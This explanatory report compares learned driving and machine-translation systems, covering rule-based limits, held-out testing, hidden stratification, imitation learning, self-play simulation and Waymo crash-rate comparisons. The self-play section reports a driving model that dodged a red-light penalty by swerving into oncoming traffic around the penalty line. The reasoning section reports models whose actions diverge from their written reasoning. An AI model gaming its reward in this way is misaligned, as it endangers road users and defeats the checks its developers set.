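# Automated driving and machine translation: how systems built on learned patterns work, where they fail, and what would justify relying on them

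## What does it mean for a driving or translation system to be built on patterns?

In automated driving, a computer system does some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. In machine translation, software converts text from one human language into another. Engineers first attempted both with hand-written rules. Both kinds of system now get much of their behaviour from recorded examples. A computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs resemble what human drivers or translators did. A system made this way is called *pattern-based*, or *learned*.

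The two tasks are useful to compare because their failures differ so much in visibility. Bystanders can see a car run past a stop signal, but a patient who cannot read the English original of a label has no way to notice that the translation is wrong.

### Two hand-written rules, and why they multiply

Take the duty to stop for a school bus. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* sets it out in a few lines, and a programmer could turn them into something like this:

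```
IF   a school bus has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student
AND  its visual signal is operating
AND  NOT (the highway has separate roadways AND the bus is on the other one)
THEN stop before reaching the bus, and stay there until
     the bus moves, OR its driver signals you on, OR the signal goes off
```

The term "separate roadways" needs its own definition. In Texas, roadways count as separate if a physical barrier divides the two directions, but not if only a left-turn lane does. Texas also makes an exception on controlled-access highways for buses in loading zones where pedestrians may not cross. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, drivers in California don't have to stop for a bus on the other side of any road with two or more lanes each way. If a bus is unloading on the far side of a five-lane road with a turn lane down the middle,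 a driver must therefore stop in Texas but not in California.

*State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviews the laws of 54 US jurisdictions as of April 2022. All 54 require drivers approaching a school bus from behind to stop. For oncoming drivers on undivided roads, 42 always require a stop and 12 require one only on some roads, usually those with fewer than four lanes (fewer than five in Utah, and only two in Washington State). For oncoming drivers on divided roads, five require a stop, 40 don't, and in nine it depends on the number of lanes. In New Jersey, drivers on divided roads don't have to stop but must slow to 10 mph. Some statutes were so vague that the researchers checked the state's driver handbook to see how the state interpreted them.

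A patient programmer could still write 54 versions. The harder problem is defining the conditions. "A school bus has stopped" and "its signal is operating" are facts about the street, but a camera delivers only pixels. The programmer would have to specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a school bus with its lamps flashing, at dusk, half hidden by a truck, with low sun on the glass. Each attempt needs exceptions, and the exceptions need exceptions. Mistakes about these conditions can happen even when nobody is confused about the law. In Austin in January 2026, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) recounts, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the signals were active. The worker mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

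Now a dosage instruction: "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain." Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, split such a direction into a verb (take), a dose (one tablet), a route (by mouth), a frequency (once daily) and auxiliary information (for pain). A rule-based translator into Spanish could hold a small table for each slot and a template to put the pieces in order: *Tome una tableta por vía oral una vez al día para el dolor.*

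The tables then have to grow to cover more cases. Two tablets need a plural. In Spanish, "patch" is masculine and "tablet" is feminine, and the verb also changes because a patch is applied, not swallowed. Prescribers also type free text. One example in Pais and colleagues is "500 mg before procedure", which gives no number of tablets and no route. A dictionary can't supply those, because the number depends on the strength of the tablet in the bottle. The program can't translate any phrase missing from the tables. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a chain pharmacy in the Bronx whose program could not translate "dropperful" or "for thirty days". A wrong translation that the program doesn't flag is worse. AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels* includes a label error in which "once a day" became "eleven times per day", presumably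 because *once* is also the Spanish word for eleven.

### Learning from examples

The alternative is to collect examples instead of writing a rule. Each example pairs an input with a desired output, such as a few seconds of camera images with the path a human driver then took, or an English sentence with a translator's Spanish version. The system is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so are the outputs.

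A *loss* $\ell$ puts a number on how far an output falls from the desired one. For driving it might be the squared distance between the proposed path and the human's. For translation it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the system assigned to the translator's actual next word, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

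$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The computer calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this an enormous number of times, without anyone writing down what a school bus looks like.

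A system could reach a low loss by memorising its examples, but that would not help it on the street. So developers set some examples aside, never train on them, and measure the error there. This is called *held-out testing*. Pais and colleagues used it, though their task was rewriting prescribers' English into clear English, not translation. They adapted an existing language model using 1.5 million of about 1.6 million directions in Amazon Pharmacy's records, each pairing what the prescriber typed with what a pharmacist approved. They kept 20,000 others for automatic scoring and 1,200 for people to read. The amount of data mattered a great deal. The model did worse than a set of hand-written rules when trained on 100 pairs, but with 1.5 million it scored slightly higher than MEDIC, the team's own preferred system, on two standard measures of similarity to the approved text.

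Systems are often built only partly on learned patterns. In MEDIC, hand-written rules tidy the input, a learned model picks out details such as the dose and frequency, and more hand-written rules assemble the result and halt if, say, the frequency is missing.

Two features of the average loss cause most of the later problems. It weights each kind of case by how often it appears in the examples, and it measures distance from the desired output rather than harm. "Every 4 hours" and "every 12 hours" differ by one number, and Pais and colleagues warn that a medication direction with that sort of error can still score well.

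### What a low average error leaves open

Suppose a system processes a million dosage directions and gets 99.9% of them right, so it makes 1,000 errors. Suppose also that 1,000 of the million directions are for medicines taken once a week, and that the system gets half of those wrong.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly directions | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| All others | 999,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
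| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The error rate on weekly directions is a thousand times the rate on the rest, and the headline figure is still 99.9%. If the developers fixed the weekly cases completely, the headline would creep up to 99.95%. If the system instead got *every* weekly case wrong, it would slip to 99.85%. (The numbers are made up but the hazard isn't: Pais and colleagues cite the danger of entering "once weekly" as "once daily" for methotrexate, a mistake that can kill.)

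If a class makes up a share $p$ of cases and the overall error rate is $E$, the error rate on that class can be anything up to $E/p$. When both are 0.001, that limit is 1, so the system could get every case in the class wrong. A modest held-out test may not reveal the problem. A random test set of 1,200 directions would contain about one weekly direction on average, and roughly three times in ten it would contain none.

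Medical imaging researchers call this *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the overall scores concealed. These subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled or subtle in appearance, or the model had relied on an incidental feature that usually accompanied the disease. The size of the gap doesn't carry over from X-rays to street scenes, but an overall score can hide poor performance on a small subset there too.

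The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each subset that matters, as *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises. Separate results can greatly change what a reader concludes. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, for instance, 7% of machine-translated sections had clinically impactful errors in Spanish, compared with 92% in Somali. But someone has to think of each subset and have a label for it. Language is easy to record, but test data won't have a label for "bus half hidden by a truck at dusk" unless someone adds it. Researchers have tried using software to find clusters of cases that a system handles poorly, without needing labels. This helps, but a class with no examples in the test data will not show up in any cluster.

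### Distribution shift and the long tail

Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so testing on them measures only how well the system handles new examples of the same kind. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used.

Sometimes a system meets inputs unlike those it learned from, as when a car whose recordings come from dry cities meets snow, or a translator trained mostly on news gets a hospital discharge summary. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* describes the learned translators now in common use as strong between languages that share a large stock of translated text, but often weaker on subjects that need specialised vocabulary. In other cases the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. The five-lane road with the bus on the far side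 can look identical in California and in Texas. A system that has learned from a great deal of Californian driving to carry on will wrongly carry on in Texas, and more Californian data would only reinforce the error.

The *long tail* is a separate difficulty that would remain even if nothing shifted. It consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. The car will then meet an odd event about every hundred miles, nearly always of a different kind from the last.

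*Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on building simulations from dashcam video, points out that each extra hour of fleet driving mostly yields more ordinary scenes, so rare ones become steadily more expensive to collect. Roadworks are the paper's main example because several kinds of rarity occur there together: barrels and temporary signs, lane closures that contradict the stored map, and a police officer directing traffic by hand. Rare conditions also combine, so a system may have plenty of examples of fog and of flaggers but hardly any of a flagger in fog.

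### Average performance, reliability and safety

People often use "average performance" and "reliability" interchangeably, which causes confusion. *Average performance* is the score over some collection of cases. *Reliability* is consistent performance over stated conditions and over time. Suppose two cars have the same average error rate, but one makes its errors at random and the other makes all of them on wet nights. Only the first is reliable on wet nights. Time matters because developers keep releasing new versions, and the results of testing last year's software may not apply to this year's.

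*Safety* means that the risk of harm is acceptable, where risk combines how often something goes wrong with how bad the result is. People have to judge what level of risk is acceptable, since a test score cannot determine that. A system can be perfectly reliable but unsafe if it makes the same dangerous mistake every time. A system can also be made safer by limiting what it does.

The pharmacy study shows the last point nicely. Its measure of risk was the near-miss, an error that someone would catch before it reached the patient. MEDIC wrote a direction in roughly 80% of the 1,200 hand-checked cases and declined the rest. On the cases it accepted, the model trained on 1.5 million pairs actually did *better*, with 0.58 times as many near-misses. Over all the cases that model had 1.51 times as many, because it also wrote directions for the hard ones. So which is the better system? By text similarity,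 narrowly the learned model; by near-misses, MEDIC, provided that a competent technician is there to write the directions it declines. (On the most severe errors the study found no significant difference between the two.)

In driving, the "stated conditions" are formally called the *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. A system might be designed for certain districts of one city, below a certain speed, with no snow. The long tail also exists inside this domain, since roadworks and stray dogs turn up even in the best-mapped district.

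The engineering standards body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both. At both levels a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible throughout; "driver assistance" below means Level 2. Levels 3 to 5 are *automated driving systems*, which perform the complete driving task while engaged. At Level 3 a person must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 nobody has to take over within the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for, and at Level 5 the system has no such limits. The levels describe how driving is divided between person and system, not how well the system drives, so a Level 4 car could still drive badly.

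A web translator has a much looser boundary, since it accepts whatever someone pastes into it. This report follows *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* in using *translation* for written text and *interpreting* for spoken language in real time. Phone apps blur this distinction by turning speech into text, translating the text and reading the result aloud. A mistake at one step carries through to the next.

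### Patterns and reasoning

"Pattern-based" describes how a system was made. It does not settle whether the finished system reasons or understands.

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) holds that collecting more data is not the key to the long tail of rare situations, because changing rules and conflicting information call for "causal and logical deliberation that pattern matching cannot provide". This may well describe how many driving systems behave in strange situations, but it is a claim about behaviour, and only tests of behaviour can support it. The survey's remedy, better reasoning, still relies on learned parameters. The "reasoning models" that developers now try out in driving, which generate a written chain of reasoning before they act, also got their parameters from examples.

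The written reasoning doesn't settle the matter in the other direction either. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, assembled a set of rare driving scenarios and measured whether the models' actions agreed with their written reasoning. Often they didn't. Wagner and colleagues take this to suggest that the models can reason better than they drive. A less generous reading is that the text is only loosely connected to whatever produces the steering. On either reading, correct reasoning about a flagger with a stop paddle is weak evidence that the car will stop.

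## How did learned systems come to drive cars, and what is still done by other means?

### From a wooded path to the DARPA races

The best-known early learned driver was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. A neural network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose strengths are the parameters. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes a network that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and an even coarser picture from a laser range finder, then picked one of 45 steering directions. It had only 29 units between input and output, and therefore roughly 37,000 connections.

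Pomerleau trained ALVINN on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, because collecting enough real ones would have been laborious. It then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. A hand-programmed system from the same university drove the course about as accurately and twice as fast, but the university's vision groups had needed many months of development and tuning to reach that level, while ALVINN's training took half an hour. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that ALVINN could by then learn in under five minutes from watching a person drive, and reached 20 mph.

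The system could only follow a road. At a fork, it sometimes favoured both branches, and the van's steering swung back and forth between them. It had no map and could not plan a stop.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded a successor called DAVE, a radio-controlled model car that learned from hours of human driving. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAVE averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles eventually produced better results. In 2004 no entrant got much beyond seven miles into a desert course of well over a hundred miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, with Stanford University's Stanley in first place, and in 2007 Carnegie Mellon's Boss won an Urban Challenge that added junctions and other traffic. These teams divided the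 driving into stages instead of relying on one network to turn pictures into steering. Google recruited several of their leading engineers for the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020.

### The modular design

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second. There is a cyclist 30 metres ahead, riding the same way at 5 metres per second, and a van parked at the kerb 50 metres ahead. A *modular* system handles this in stages:

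1. **Sensing.** Cameras record the scene. Many cars also carry *lidar*, which times the return of laser pulses, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. The car compares what it senses with a stored map to work out where it is.
2. **Detection and tracking.** A detector draws a box around the cyclist and another around the van. A tracker links the cyclist's box to the one from a tenth of a second earlier, which gives her speed.
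3. **Prediction.** The system estimates where she will go. At these speeds the car would catch her in about 4.3 seconds, some 51 metres from where it is now, just as she has to swing out around the van.
4. **Planning.** The planner compares possible paths, such as slowing down behind her or moving over early, and scores each for progress, comfort and risk. It throws out any that break a fixed constraint, such as crossing a red light.
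5. **Control.** A controller turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking, many times a second.

Learned patterns now account for more of this than they once did. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes modular systems in which deep learning (training networks with many layers) helped only with detection, the initial interpretation of the scene. Developers have since extended it to prediction and planning. Control has changed least, because engineers understand the physics of a car well and can write down the equations. Even in the end-to-end research system that Rowe, Girgis and colleagues describe in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the learned part produces a path and a conventional controller follows it.

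Much of the hand-made structure that survives is in maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of drivable lanes. The map stores each lane as a centreline and links two lanes wherever a vehicle may legally go from one to the other, so software can plan a route from the map alone. It also has lines marking where a car must stop for lights, signs and crossings.

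Such a map also determines which distinctions the system can draw. The Tartu map uses the same kind of line for "stop" and "yield" signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield line and gave no penalty for driving over one. As a result, the system regularly ran stop signs when they tested it on simulated roads where stop signs counted. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, there was nobody at the junction to give way to, so the violation was perhaps harmless. In another 14%, failing to stop created a dangerous situation.

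### One network from camera to path

A modular system lets engineers inspect what passes between stages. If the car hits the cyclist, they can check whether the detector missed her or the predictor got her path wrong. But each stage passes on only the information its designers chose, so a box labelled "cyclist" doesn't show that she is looking over her shoulder.

*End-to-end* designs train a single network, or a chain of networks trained together, to go from sensor data to a driving output. Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia built an influential one. They argued that people choose intermediate targets such as "find the lane markings" partly because people can understand them, and that these targets may not lead to the best driving. They therefore trained the network only to imitate human drivers' steering, using about 72 hours of recordings. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed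 in lane, and they included extra curves so that the network couldn't achieve a low average loss by mostly going straight. The network had about 250,000 parameters, and the team found that some of its units responded to the outline of the road, though nobody had labelled road edges.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, a person intervened about every five minutes. The car was impressive at following lanes but still far from driverless.

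Later designs output a planned path instead of a steering angle, and some adapt a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on a broad range of text and images. Waymo's *EMMA* (2024), which adapts Google's general-purpose model Gemini, takes camera images and outputs the planned path, the objects around the car and the road layout as plain text. The hope is that a model trained on text about police officers and flooded roads will need fewer driving examples of them. However, the results reported for EMMA are benchmark scores, not miles driven without anyone at the wheel.

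Rowe and colleagues, some of them at the autonomous-truck developer Torc Robotics, describe a "decisive shift" in the field towards end-to-end models. Tesla and the British company Wayve also build on these models. The label can mislead, because an end-to-end network may sit inside a system that still has a map, a conventional controller and hand-written checks on the path. EMMA, an end-to-end model, also reports the objects it detects, much as a modular system would, but it doesn't necessarily use them to produce its path. Wagner and colleagues found that driving models often don't act on their own written reasoning, which is a reason for caution about assuming that the reported objects explain the path.

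In a modular system, an engineer can often fix a fault in one stage and test that stage again. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no clear boundary between the part that interprets the image and the part that steers. Fixing a fault in such a system usually means more or different training, which can change behaviour elsewhere.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar?

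Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also use lidar (L.A. Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*).

A camera records only brightness and colour, so software has to infer distance from perspective, apparent size and movement, and it can be wrong. Lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works better in fog and rain.

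One argument for using cameras alone is cost. Another is that people drive by sight, so the light reaching the windscreen must contain enough information to drive. A third is that software using one kind of sensor never has to resolve conflicts between different kinds. I find the second argument weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that a human brain can drive by sight.

The argument for lidar is that it emits its own light and tends to fail in different circumstances from cameras. If cameras missed one obstacle in a thousand and lidar independently missed one in a thousand, both would miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But the failures aren't independent, since heavy fog degrades both, so the gain is smaller and can't be determined from the sensors' specifications.

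The early system ALVINN drove no noticeably worse when Pomerleau gave it a blank range image showing no obstacles. But it was only following a road, and he expected range data to matter much more once a vehicle had to avoid things. Asked why Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped at 11 p.m., Elon Musk said the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", which are hard for a camera to detect. Lidar might struggle too, since so small an animal reflects few pulses. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the L.A. Times that there isn't enough data to call one type of self-driving technology safer than the rest.

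### Why copying human drivers is fragile

Rowe and colleagues describe copying recorded human driving as still the dominant way to train end-to-end models, whatever the sensors. This method, called *imitation learning* or behaviour cloning, has a weakness in driving because the car's output changes its next input, which doesn't happen when translating a list of separate dosage labels.

If the network steers slightly too far left, the camera then shows the road from a little left of where a human driver would have been. The recordings contain few views like that, because competent drivers seldom get into that position. The next output is therefore likely to be a bit worse, and the view after it even less like the recordings. Pomerleau had already warned that a network needs to be trained on examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

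Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a trip consists of $T$ decisions, and each moment of driving has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner $\hat\pi$ departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations that the *expert* meets. Then the learner's expected total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ compares with the expert's, $J(\pi^*)$, as follows:

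$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Over $T$ decisions, the chance of making at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into a situation its training never covered, and every later decision is also wrong, for a total of up to $T$ mistakes. Multiplying the two gives the bound $T^2\varepsilon$.

At ten decisions a second, $T=1{,}000$ is 100 seconds of driving. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the chance of a mistake in that time is 1%, and the first mistake could spoil as many as 1,000 steps, so the bound is 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the bound becomes $uT\varepsilon$ if training covers the situations that the *learner* reaches. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately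 afterwards. With $u=1$, the bound is 0.01, a thousand times lower.

That comparison somewhat overstates the second method's advantage. Its $\varepsilon$ is an error rate on the messier situations the learner itself gets into, and may be harder to reduce to 0.00001. Also, $u$ is small only where mistakes are easy to recover from. A car that has drifted towards the lane edge can steer back, but one that has pulled out in front of a truck may be unable to recover, and then $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Both figures are also upper bounds, so the actual values may be lower.

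Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect training data from the situations the learner itself gets into. The learner drives, an expert records the right action at each point, and those examples are added to the training set before the next round. They tested it on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary imitation, extra laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Mario game, a learner trained by ordinary imitation kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting free.

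Running the early rounds of DAgger on a public road would be dangerous. Bojarski and colleagues found a cheap partial substitute by mounting extra cameras to the left and right of the central one. Each side camera showed what the road would look like if the car had drifted, and the team paired those images with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

### Learning in simulation

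In a simulator, a system can learn from its mistakes without hurting anyone. Simulators also allow *reinforcement learning*, in which the system learns by trial and error instead of copying human actions. The system acts, a formula adds points for progress and deducts them for collisions and the like, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *self-play*, copies of the system also drive the other cars.

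In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system through self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. The system saw no human driving in training, yet it beat earlier systems on recorded real-world scenes. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. But the other cars in that test were also controlled by self-play systems, and human drivers are less predictable.

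The Tartu project tried to reproduce this, but on one standard set of simulated routes its two models scored only 30 and 29, against 93 for Gigaflow's. They were about a tenth of the size and had trained on a different map, so the lower scores don't refute the original result. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for touching it. In about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. Reinforcement learning still depends on hand-written rules, but people now write them to score the driving rather than to control it, and a gap in those rules can produce behaviour that no human driver would have taught.

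The simulated physics also needs care. Early versions of the Tartu cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team limited tyre grip. They also made little progress in a more realistic simulator until the team randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration during training.

Gigaflow's driver received the exact positions of everything around it, which cameras don't provide. To work from camera images instead, Rowe and colleagues first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with exact positions. They then used DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, to train a "student" on crude rendered pictures in which vehicles are boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. Finally, they retrained only the student's perception on real images. In a photorealistic simulator, the student's average score was 38.5, against 35.7 for the same design trained on human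 driving. It did worse in the most extreme scenes (21.6 against 32.5), and on average it completed only about half of each route.

A car can also score well on the measure it was trained on and still confuse people. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. The method therefore uses recordings of people again, this time to limit how far the system departs from human driving.

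### Who runs driverless services now

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 American metropolitan areas where it operated in October 2026, with about a dozen more cities in preparation. It then had roughly 4,000 cars. The news site Semafor reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

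Most of the service is concentrated in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio or Denver. Waymo reports 271.3 million *rider-only miles* (miles with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. The city figures in this total cover only five areas, so they provide little direct evidence about the newest ones.

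Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, according to data from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of its miles carried no passenger. Waymo has not used freeways for commercial rides since November, when California barred its driverless cars from them and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

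Its American rivals are much smaller and face restrictions of their own. Zoox, which builds its robotaxi from scratch, needed an exemption from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas. Tesla's service in Austin runs limited hours, and federal regulators are investigating whether its purpose-built Cybercab was properly certified. Local governments often have little say. In California, a state commission decides where robotaxis may expand, and San Diego's council has asked for some of that authority, according to the L.A. Times.

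In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were all carrying passengers without drivers in large cities by the end of 2025. Baidu said in October 2025 that Apollo Go had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week. That figure is the company's own count and is a year older than the Californian figure of about 357,000, so the two can't be used to tell which country is ahead.

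## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, according to the L.A. Times. The fleet also grew, so the rise doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous. To compare them with human drivers, researchers divide crashes by miles driven and try to match the type of crash, type of road and location. These comparisons strongly favour Waymo's cars on city streets, but there is too little published data to judge other operators.

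### Making the two crash rates comparable

Driverless crash data come mostly from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Data on human drivers' crashes come mostly from police records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, explains why the two match poorly. The federal order originally covered any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. Even then they often don't, and about a third of injury crashes never reach the police.

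In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had 372 incidents on public roads with no human driver aboard from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would have reported at most 64 of these to the police. Counting only those 64, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Counting all 372 gives Waymo a rate of 7.4, which is 83% higher than the human rate, but this compares all of Waymo's incidents with only the human crashes that were reported to the police.

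A change in the reporting threshold can also distort a trend. The L.A. Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025, so the new rule may account for some of that fall.

Counting only crashes that end with a tow truck doesn't solve the problem, because operators send a truck for any automated car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal files where only the automated car was towed, against 159 where the other party's vehicle was towed.

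A driverless fleet's crash rate should also be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that has one collision every 100 miles is doing as well as they are, yet it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

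Waymo's own comparison therefore counts crashed vehicles. It uses human crashes from the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of such crashes that nobody reports. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the human injury-crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

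### What Waymo's figures show

About 89% of Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | −95% |
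| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts. They give the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced these numbers by chance. They don't allow for errors in the human benchmark. The serious-injury rate rests on just three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, but even the top of its interval is 85% below the benchmark. (Waymo's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes, which the L.A. Times gives as 841 people, is a count of crashes.)

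Waymo's percentage advantage varies between cities mainly because the human crash rates vary. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles.

The difference between Waymo's injury crash count and the benchmark also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

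The method behind these figures has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and matched the human benchmarks by vehicle type, road type and location. According to Jang's summary, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer. The later figures show the same pattern over nearly five times the distance. Kris Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, so the study is not independent.

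The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, but these were third-party liability claims, which depend partly on fault. If another driver hits a Waymo car from behind at a red light, the collision appears in the crash figures but would not normally lead to a successful claim against Waymo. The claims results therefore support the crash results, although the two measure slightly different things.

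### An independent check

The IIHS study is the most useful check on these findings because its researchers don't work for Waymo and used a different method. They tried to remove the driverless-car incidents that a human driver wouldn't have reported, rather than estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

The three researchers cut 1,692 federal reports to 977 separate incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on the car. That left 736 incidents across all operators. For each one, they read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring damage to costly sensors. They always counted an incident if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the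 three had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They counted 159 incidents as reportable, including the doubtful ones.

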